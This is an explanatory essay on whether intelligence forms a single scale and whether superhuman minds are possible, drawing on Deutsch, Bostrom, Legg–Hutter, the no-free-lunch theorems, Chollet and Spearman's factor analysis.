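# Whether general intelligence is a single quantity, and whether intelligence beyond the human level requires mystical assumptions

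## The two questions and the positions people take on them

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many subjects. Philosophers, psychologists, physicists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a single scale could rank all people, animals and machines by it. They also disagree about whether minds could exceed the human mind, and whether believing so requires assuming something supernatural. People's answers to the first question do not always predict their answers to the second, though writers often treat the two as one question. They do so because a scale with humans partway up seems to leave room for something higher, and without a scale the word "higher" seems to lose its meaning.

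### Rees's chimpanzee and Deutsch's reply

A short exchange between two physicists, Martin Rees and David Deutsch, illustrates the disagreement about minds beyond ours. Rees is a Cambridge cosmologist and a former president of the Royal Society. Deutsch, at Oxford, pioneered the theory of quantum computers.

In 2010, discussing the search for alien life, Rees said that people look for creatures much like themselves, with similar mathematics and technology, and that there may be intelligence in forms they cannot conceive. He added that some aspects of reality could lie beyond the capacity of human brains, "just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory". The Daily Grail's *Changing Aliens* quotes the remark in this context and traces it to *Cosmic man*, an interview in Prospect.

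Rees has made the comparison several times since. In the New Statesman (2010), he wrote that Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee. In *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, an essay republished in Confluence, he wrote that a monkey does not comprehend Darwinism or meteorology, and that people might not even be aware of the concepts they lack. He expects attempts to understand very complex systems, such as our own brains, to reach the limits of human understanding first. He thinks physicists might also never understand the bedrock nature of space and time, because the mathematics is too hard. He calls all this a hunch, and suggests that some insights may have to wait for a post-human intelligence. When the website Edge asked contributors which scientific idea was ready for retirement, Rees nominated the belief stated in the title of his reply, *We'll Never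 Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014).

Deutsch rejects the comparison with chimpanzees in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces. He argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, and that to suppose any deeper incapacity is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He uses the term "universal explainer" for a being that can create and understand any explanation that can exist. He holds that humans are already universal explainers, and he calls every such being a person, whatever it is made of.

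Rees calls Deutsch's book "provocative and excellent", and Deutsch praises Rees as a physicist in the Prospect interview. *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Scientific American's review of the book, concludes that the vision is delusional and that Rees's view is more scientific.

### The basic terms

Any comparison of minds starts from an ability profile, a list of how well a person, animal or machine does on each of many kinds of task. A child's profile might include results for mental arithmetic, vocabulary, drawing from memory and finding the way home. The question about the scale is whether one number can replace such a list without losing important information.

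Psychologists use correlation, a number between −1 and +1, to measure how much people who do well on one test tend to do well on another. It is positive when high scores on one test go with high scores on the other, negative when they go with low scores, and near zero when there is neither trend.

Researchers usually compare AI systems by scoring them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. A benchmark score therefore covers only the part of a system's profile that the benchmark's designers chose to include.

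Deutsch's reasoning draws on computational universality, a machine's ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A program is a list of instructions that a machine can carry out step by step. An ordinary laptop has this ability, but a pocket calculator with a fixed set of functions doesn't, however fast it is.

### Three meanings of "intelligence is one thing"

Someone who calls intelligence one thing may mean that it is a single quantity, like weight. Everyone would then have some amount of it and could be ranked in a single order from least to most intelligent.

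Deutsch means that general intelligence is one kind of ability, which a being either has or lacks. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by an admirer, quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". The Deep Dish's *Book Review The Beginning of Infinity* summarises the ability as that of creating explanatory knowledge, with no limit to what it can do once you have it. This claim gives no way of ranking the beings that have the ability.

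Intelligence might also have one cause, a single mechanism in the brain or the machine that produces good performance on all tasks. The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected this view for humans. He thought people are predisposed to carry out a variety of more specific intellectual operations, as the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

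None of these claims entails either of the others. In the decathlon, for example, a points table turns each athlete's results in ten events into one total, a single quantity that ranks them all. But no single organ or talent produces both the sprint and the pole vault, and no sharp line divides people who have decathlon ability from people who have none.

Computers can share one kind of general ability without being ranked by a single quantity. Given enough time and memory, a machine either can run every program or it cannot. Among machines that can, one may have a faster processor and another a larger memory, so which does better depends on the job. Their shared ability also requires several mechanisms: somewhere to keep the instructions, a part that carries them out and a way of choosing which comes next. A machine that lacks any of these loses the ability altogether.

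Even if one learning procedure produced every skill an animal or machine has, that would not put them all in a single ranking. If one copy of the procedure spent years learning chess and another spent years learning Portuguese, each would be better than the other at something. The procedure need not produce a threshold either, since it might work poorly in a worm, better in a crow and better still in a person.

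Evidence for one of the three claims is therefore not by itself evidence for the others. Finding that one number summarises a set of test scores well would not show what produces the scores, or that there is a threshold which people have crossed and chimpanzees have not.

### What "superintelligence" means

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not think he was describing anything occult. His abstract presents the paper as an attempt to take more of the magic out of the brain, with a theory of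 how groups of brain cells work together.

The definition of superintelligence now in common use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Good compares the machine with the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, while Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. Both definitions compare abilities one activity or domain at a time, and neither requires adding them up into a single total.

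Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades a machine's performance within any one class of problems as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal, where optimal means that nothing could do better. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every class of cognitive problem. The optimal grade covers cases like noughts and crosses, where a competent human can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

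Bostrom expanded on his own definition when Fitch interviewed him for *Letter from Utopia*. He said that cognitive performance includes understanding what other people are thinking and trying to do, though a machine could have that understanding without caring about them. His definition does not include omnipotence, which he said "belongs more to theology". He added that a machine that could do everything people do, only much faster, would already be enough to reshape the world on a massive scale.

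That last remark bears on what "beyond ours" means. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence: a mind that does what a human does but faster, a large system of smaller minds working together, and a mind of higher quality that can do intellectual work humans in practice cannot. A machine could therefore qualify on speed alone. Deutsch doesn't object to the idea of fast machines, but he denies that a mind could have greater reach, meaning that it could understand something people never could with any amount of time and equipment. A person can consistently expect Bostrom's superintelligence and agree with Deutsch about reach.

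### Where the main authors stand

Bostrom describes progress in AI along an approximate scale. In the passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, a system starts far below the human baseline, reaches rough parity with it, later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and may end up vastly above that. He acknowledges that abilities are uneven, and points out that bats interpret sonar better than people do. He also doesn't treat the human level as a natural ceiling. In a short piece for Edge, he contrasts human brain power with the speed of light, which is a fixed constant. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* complains that Bostrom's book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence without devoting much space to defining it.

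Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He accepts that machines already exceed people in some dimensions, as a calculator does in arithmetic, and expects kinds of thinking that don't exist in biology. But he predicts that no single machine will be better than people at everything people do, and he compares belief in a superhuman AI takeover to religious belief.

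Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject the scale, arguing that any way of combining so many abilities into one number would be arbitrary. They expect AI to be what they call strange intelligence, superhuman in some domains and worse than human in others, with occasional errors that few people would make. They think this is much more likely than a machine that outperforms people in virtually every intellectual task.

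Deutsch's position does not fit the question about scale very well, because he holds that there is one kind of general intelligence. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* also reproduces his guess that every true AI would be a person in his sense. In his view, such an AI would arrive in a single jump from something much less powerful, and a program that got better at imitating people would be no closer to it. He marks part of this as a tentative assumption.

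| | Is there one scale of intelligence? | Are minds beyond ours possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | Asserts one kind of ability, which a being has or lacks | Faster ones with more memory, yes; none with greater reach |
| Rees | Takes no stand | Probably, and they may grasp what people cannot |
| Bostrom | Yes, approximately, and it runs far past the human level | Yes, in virtually all domains |
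| Kelly | No | In some dimensions, yes; in all of them together, no |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | No, or none that is not arbitrary | Yes in places, alongside gaps; across the board, much less likely |

Kelly, like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, starts from the premise that intelligence has no single scale. All three expect machines to be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. Kelly takes the lack of a single scale as a reason to stop talking about superhuman AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use it to warn that a system's failure at something absurdly easy does not by itself show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. They also take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's concern that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

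Supporters of the opposite premise also disagree with each other. Bostrom and Deutsch both describe a general intelligence that humans have and most machines so far have lacked. Bostrom thinks it comes in amounts and sees no reason to believe the human amount is the largest possible. Deutsch thinks of it as a threshold, with no further threshold beyond it.

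## What it takes to put intelligence on one scale

Ranking people, animals and machines on a single scale of intelligence requires choosing a rule that turns each one's abilities into one number. Different rules can produce different rankings from the same abilities.

Suppose that three systems take tests of language, planning and perception, each marked out of 100.

| System | Language | Planning | Perception | Average, equal weights | Average, language counted twice |
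|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 30 | 53.3 | 62.5 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 25 | 36.7 | 40 |

One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If systems A and B both beat system C on every test, every weighted average of the scores ranks C last, no matter how much weight language gets compared with perception.

Neither A nor B dominates the other. With equal weights, B leads by 55 to 53.3, but counting language twice puts A ahead by 62.5 to 55. If planning and perception share the remaining weight equally, A leads once language has more than four elevenths of the total, or about 36 per cent, which is barely above its 33 per cent share under equal weights.

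A test designer can also give one skill extra weight without noticing. Someone might replace the language test with one test of reading and one of writing, then average all four results, which counts language twice. Marking can also change the overall ranking. If a new marking scheme raised A's language score from 90 to 96 and left every other score alone, A would lead B even with equal weights, although the three systems would still rank in the same order on the language test. Someone who cares most about avoiding failures might judge each system by its weakest score instead of its average, which favours B by 55 to 30.

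Dominance is a partial ordering, which means it ranks some pairs and leaves others, such as A and B, unranked. A complete ordering ranks every pair, allowing ties. A weighted average gives a complete ordering, but only after someone has chosen the weights. If one system is ahead of another under every choice of weights, it must be ahead on each test, since someone could put all the weight on any one of them. Dominance therefore gives the rankings that people can accept without agreeing on weights.

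### Intelligence as a bundle of abilities

Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows, because a single exception rules it out. People still readily say that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this way of talking in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), where he compares intelligence with physical strength.

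Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping things. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no objective answer, since one might win at boxing and the other lift more. The word "strength" is still useful because the abilities it covers usually go together. Alexander thinks people could fairly abandon the concept if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped in a fight. He applies the same reasoning to intelligence. Einstein is clearly more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven.

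Alexander's evidence that intellectual abilities go together is a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university admissions test. For comparison, he gives a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's dominant and non-dominant hands. He also notes that the former chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. He thinks it is right to be surprised both that the best chess player in the world scored no higher and that someone selected only for chess scored so high.

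The choice of weights matters less when abilities are positively correlated. Two examiners might combine verbal and mathematical scores, one weighting verbal three times as heavily as mathematics and the other doing the reverse. If both tests have the same spread of scores and correlate at 0.72, the examiners' totals correlate at 0.92. If the tests are uncorrelated, the totals correlate at only 0.60. When the positive correlation between abilities is strong, many reasonable scales will produce roughly the same ranking, though they will still disagree about people who are much stronger in some abilities than in others.

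Those figures describe people, and psychologists use a general factor (g) to summarise people's scores on many mental tests. Alexander extends the pattern to other species and to AI. Humans do better than chimpanzees, cows and fish on both halves of the SAT, and the language model GPT-4 does better on both than its predecessors GPT-2 and GPT-3. The animal comparison is weak evidence, since an animal that cannot read will fail both halves regardless of its other abilities. Alexander's explanation of the pattern is more substantial. He argues that a larger neural network, arranged more cleverly and trained on more data, tends to improve at many tasks together. He doesn't expect it to improve at everything, and notes that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way either. On this view, the usefulness of the word "intelligence" depends on the group being compared, so it could work well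 for people but badly for a mixed group of people and machines.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid picking tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of any agent, human or not, by how well it achieves goals across every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. Their formula is a weighted sum:

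Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent's policy, a rule that picks an action for every possible history of what has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
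- Υ(π) is the resulting score, a single number between 0 and 1.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it. Legg and Hutter justify this preference by Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than an explanation needs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, under this weighting, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost all of an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

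The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's measure needs a reference machine, a particular universal computer on which to measure every program. Changing the machine can change how agents rank. Suppose only two environments exist, a maze and a card game. Agent P's expected reward is 0.5 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game, and agent Q's is 0.7 and 0.2. On a machine where the maze takes 3 bits and the card game takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and Q wins by 0.094 to 0.091. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, P wins by 0.128 to 0.047.

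For some purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. A translation program can convert one machine's language into another's, so switching machines changes K, the length of the shortest program, by at most a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when the task is to predict a sequence, switching adds only a fixed number of mistakes. But the intelligence measure has K in an exponent, so a shift of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024.

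Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of weights can move an agent's score across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action brings either full reward for ever or none. If that environment carries 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent scores above 0.999 if it starts with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but its score falls almost to zero when the rewarded action is one it doesn't take. They also show that any policy a computer could follow, even doing nothing, gets almost the top score under some choice of weights.

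These are deliberately perverse choices, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. But it is difficult to define a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out some universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI gives a theory of intelligence only relative to a machine.

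Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can approach the exact score in the limit. So they had to approximate it to build a usable test.

Using dominance instead of weights doesn't work across all environments either. Leike and Hutter prove that when the list contains every computable environment, no policy dominates any other. If two policies behave differently at some point, there is an environment that leads up to that point and then rewards the first policy's choice forever and punishes any other, and another environment that does the opposite. In the example above, A dominates C only because the list contains just three tests, none of them designed to reward C's particular choices. Claims that one mind exceeds another therefore need a limited list of tasks. Bostrom's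 definition of superintelligence includes such a limit in the words "domains of interest".

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems give a related result for learning and search. No algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, because an algorithm that does better on some problems does correspondingly worse on the rest.

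An example with coin tosses shows why. Three tosses have eight possible sequences, and a predictor sees the first two tosses and guesses the third. One predictor always guesses that the third toss will repeat the second, and another always guesses the opposite. Each is right in four of the eight sequences, and so is any other rule, because every opening pair is followed once by heads and once by tails. The theorem depends on giving every sequence the same weight. In a world where results tend to repeat, the first predictor does better.

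The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses these theorems to argue against superintelligence in a 2017 essay, later updated on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He accepts that the theorems cover all possible problems without weighting them by how likely they are, so he doesn't rest his case on the proof. He proposes more broadly that adapting a brain or a network to one set of problems handicaps it on others. His analogy is an organism fitter than every existing species in every environment. It would have to withstand heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says such a creature can be defined but could not exist. He thinks the same of a single network that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, moves with agility and factors huge numbers quickly.

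A reader's comment below the essay objects that the theorems do not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a limit beyond which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but humans could be far below it. System C in the table could improve on all three tests by moving to B's scores. To rule out a machine that surpasses humans as B surpasses C, Hoel would need to show that humans are already at the limit.

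Hoel's examples also set a higher standard than the one he is arguing against. Bostrom's definition requires only performance far above ours, not perfect Go. A machine could fall short of the best possible result at every task and still beat people at all of them.

The principle is a reason to doubt that a single system could be best at everything when its rivals have the same resources, since a specialist could spend all of its resources on one task. Hoel has partly changed his view. In the updated essay, he says individual AI agents now do very well at several tasks, and he expects AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

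### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The theorems came up again in December 2025, in a public argument between two prominent AI researchers. Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he gave chess as an example, saying humans are bad at it because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

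Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

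Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors replied at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and they take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They deny that humans have either ability. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they do not think is obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is good at chess only compared with other people.

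Much of the disagreement arises because Hassabis asks what a brain could learn if its resources were extended, while LeCun asks how much it can do with the resources it has. Each could be right about his own question. Neither answer settles how people compare with machines, because a brain that could in principle learn any computable task might still be slower than a machine at most of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorems against any definition of general intelligence that covers every computable task. They argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each one shrinks towards zero. That objection loses its force when the list of tasks is finite, and their own goal for AI uses a limited list. They call this goal "superhuman adaptable intelligence" and define it as the capacity to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans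 can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They expect specialised systems to reach it, with separate AIs for problems such as protein folding and doing laundry. Their case against general intelligence is therefore compatible with machines that surpass humans.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues want to score their adaptable AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to a definition of intelligence from the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is only the output of intelligence. A program can become highly skilled through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice without being good at learning. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience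 and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, but one needs a hundred games and the other a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

This removes one source of unfairness, since a system can no longer win just by having practised more, but the ranking still depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. Suppose one learner masters a language task in 10 hours and a planning task in 35, while another takes 20 hours for each. Over one task of each kind, the second learner is quicker, at 40 hours against 45. Over two language tasks and one planning task, the first is quicker, at 55 hours against 60. Chollet accepts that any measure of intelligence is tied to a range of tasks. He recommends comparing general AI with human intelligence and giving it a similar set of built-in knowledge,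 which settles the range by making human intelligence the standard. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the comparison with humans because they see no reason to hold machines to a human standard.

Chollet devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks to put his definition into practice. They are sets of abstract puzzles that people find easy but that are hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

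### Whether every composite is arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel share Legg and Hutter's idea that intelligence means succeeding at many kinds of goal in many different settings, but not their hope of giving it a single score. To build a scale, one would have to sort all mental tasks into types, decide how much each type counts and measure performance on each. One might also add a penalty for serious incompetence at something important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that if one such model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will always give a very different result.

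Human vision is one example. Picking out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs in the same total as solving verbal puzzles. Including it requires deciding how much it counts, while leaving it out would exclude a huge part of most people's thinking and a task that AI researchers have worked on for decades.

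El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports a dispute that depended on a decision of this kind. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the proof is correct, the two men could agree on everything AI can and cannot do and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligence, because Musk gives more weight to mathematics and LeCun to acting in the physical world.

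But the arbitrariness has limits. Model X and Model Y can rank A and B in the table differently, but if both use weighted averages, they must put A and C in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a comparison that holds under most models. They say that chess machines, although far better than humans at chess, are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric of narrowness. Humans don't strictly dominate a chess program, but the program would come out ahead only if chess were given an absurd weight.

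Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be a case of this sort. If a machine greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains, nearly all plausible ways of combining the domains would rank it above them. So "smarter than humans" can be meaningful without a privileged scale, contrary to Kelly's claim. But when a machine is better than people in some domains and worse in others, whether it is smarter has no definite answer. There is also some room for argument over "virtually all", because the number of domains a machine has mastered depends on how the domains are divided.

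Chilson and Schwitzgebel use their idea of strange intelligence to address the separate question of whether such a machine is likely. They define familiar intelligence by its similarity to our own. They expect machines with different architectures, training and goals to have strengths and weaknesses in unfamiliar places, and people to keep some advantages for as long as the architectures differ. They give the example of image classifiers, which are reliable under a huge range of conditions but can mistake one object for another after changes too small for a person to see. Humans have weak spots of their own, such as optical illusions. This evidence supports the prediction that AI profiles will stay uneven, but it doesn't show that the lowest scores in an uneven profile must stay below ours.

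The table also illustrates the warning they take from Schneider, that nobody should wait for a humanlike AI to appear first. Suppose B's scores are a person's, and an AI starts with C's scores, improves to A's and later reaches 95, 70 and 60. The AI starts below the person on every test and ends above the person on every test. In between, with A's scores, it is above the person on some tests and below on others. Its profile doesn't look like the person's at any stage.

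For many practical purposes, an openly chosen set of task weights is enough. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring an AI system's generality as its expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks. Someone buying software for a hospital could give most weight to the hospital's most common tasks. The weighted scores would rank the products for that hospital without assuming that a single ability called intelligence produces them. Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide important differences, because one system may fail only at very hard tasks while another with the same average fails at trivial ones. They therefore want evaluators to report how success falls as tasks get harder. That requires agreement on which tasks are hard, and difficulty often differs between people and machines. Most people struggle to multiply large numbers,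 for example, which is trivial for a calculator.

### Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a vertical axis that ranks intelligence on a single scale. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, seems to need such a scale too. But the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity* (2010) that the argument can rely on one capacity that amplifies itself, without a scale for intelligence as a whole.

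A capacity amplifies itself if having more of it makes a system better at building systems with even more of it. Skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate. Alexander gives a deliberately silly example using physical strength, in which a box of steroids has a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. We don't need a general theory of strength to see that whoever opens the box can become stronger.

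The argument works only if people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI, that machine can build a still better designer, and so on for many generations. The gains must also carry over to other abilities, such as scientific reasoning or planning; otherwise the machines would surpass us only at designing AI. The gains need not be equal or extend to every ability, and nobody has to add the abilities together.

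Weights may still have to be chosen within AI design, because it involves several skills and one machine might be better at writing code while another is better at choosing experiments. But it is easier to agree on a test for one activity than for all of them. For example, the test could be how good a system each designer can produce for a fixed task with a fixed budget.

A harder question is whether the gains would continue. If each generation is 10 per cent better at design than the last, design ability more than doubles in eight generations. But if the first improvement is 10 per cent and each later one is half the size of the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not adequately supported the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion.

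## The general factor in human and animal test scores

Alexander's comparison with physical strength depends on abilities being correlated. Hundreds of studies over more than a century have found that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at imagining how a shape would look from another side.

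The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the explanation that researchers still argue about. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared schoolchildren's exam results with their teachers' ratings, their musical ability and their performance on simple sensory tests, such as telling two almost identical notes apart. His best-known table comes from a boys' preparatory school, where his main results were based on only 22 pupils.

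| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and the correlations mostly shrink towards the bottom and right of the table. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. A single shared factor would produce it, because the correlation between two measures would be the product of how strongly each depends on the factor. The ratio of a school subject's correlation with pitch to its correlation with music should then be the same for every subject. It is 1.05 for classics, 1.06 for English and 1.14 for French, but 0.88 for mathematics. Differences of that size are not surprising with so few pupils.

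Spearman also devised a correction for unreliable measurement and checked it with target practice. A man and a woman each shot several times at the same series of numbered bands. The man's attempts correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and the man's with the woman's at 0.52. The correction divides 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36, which gives almost exactly 1, the expected result because both had aimed at the same bands. When he applied the correction to data from schoolchildren, he found a correlation of about 1 between what the intelligence measures had in common and what the sensory tests had in common.

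He concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He declined to discuss what this function was, and his wording allows for more than one.

### Extracting a factor from three tests

A general factor (g) summarises what many tests have in common. The simplest way to calculate it is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the largest share of the differences between the people tested.

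Suppose that three tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. Statisticians first rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1, which gives the three tests a total variance of 3. They then look for the weighted sum of the scores with the largest variance. Bigger weights would inflate the variance, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Since the tests are interchangeable, the best weights are equal, which makes each one 1/√3. A plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 6, made up of 3 from the tests themselves and 3 from the correlations between them (0.5 for each of the three pairs, counted twice). Multiplying each score by 1/√3 divides this variance by 3, leaving 2.

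This 2.0 is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table and equals the variance of the first component. It is 67 per cent of the total variance of 3. The other two components each have an eigenvalue of 0.5, or about 17 per cent of the total.

The 67 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the first component of three uncorrelated tests would still account for 33 per cent of the variance. The share also depends on the number of tests, and drops to 55 per cent for ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5.

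Factor analysis, which began with Spearman's work, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. In the three-test example, each test has a correlation of 0.71 with the shared factor, called its loading. Squaring the loading gives the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, which here is half. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that the usual share in real test batteries is 40 to 60 per cent.

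A general factor (g) always appears when all the correlations between test scores are positive. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, stress that this is a theorem and not a discovery about people. Psychologists discovered that the correlations are positive, which they might not have been, but extracting g adds no evidence about why they are positive.

One factor also can't reproduce real scores accurately. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. In the 1930s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a set of separate primary abilities instead of g, but those abilities also correlated with one another. Most researchers now use a hierarchy, with narrow tests at the bottom, broader verbal and spatial abilities above them, and g at the top.

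### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, used dice to show that correlations like Spearman's could arise without a general factor. He later developed this into a theory that each mental test draws on a random sample of the mind's many small, independent elements, which he called bonds.

Suppose there are 1,000 elementary skills, and a person's level in each is independent of their level in any other. Each test draws on 500 of the skills at random, and a person's score is the sum of their levels in those 500. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, half of what each measures, so their scores should correlate at about 0.5. The overlap will usually be within eight or so of 250, so chance makes little difference to the correlation.

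Three such tests therefore give the same correlations as before, with the same eigenvalue of 2.0 and the same 67 per cent of the variance. If two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the skills, their expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂). *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) derives this formula while criticising the model. A test that uses 80 per cent of the skills correlates at 0.63 with one that uses half, while a test that uses 20 per cent correlates with that same test at only 0.32. Tests that draw on more mental skills therefore have higher loadings, as more demanding tests often do in practice.

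Tredoux objects that Thomson has only cut general intelligence into pieces, since any skill can contribute to any test and each is therefore already a small amount of general ability. The arithmetic partly supports him, because the sum of a person's levels on all 1,000 skills correlates with each test at 0.71, exactly the loading that factor analysis finds. So g would measure something real here, the person's total skill, but it would not be a single cause. Two people could have the same total with almost no strengths in common, and improving one skill would leave the other 999 unchanged. In Thomson's model, then, intelligence is one thing in the sense that a single quantity usefully describes it, but not in the sense that a single mechanism produces it.

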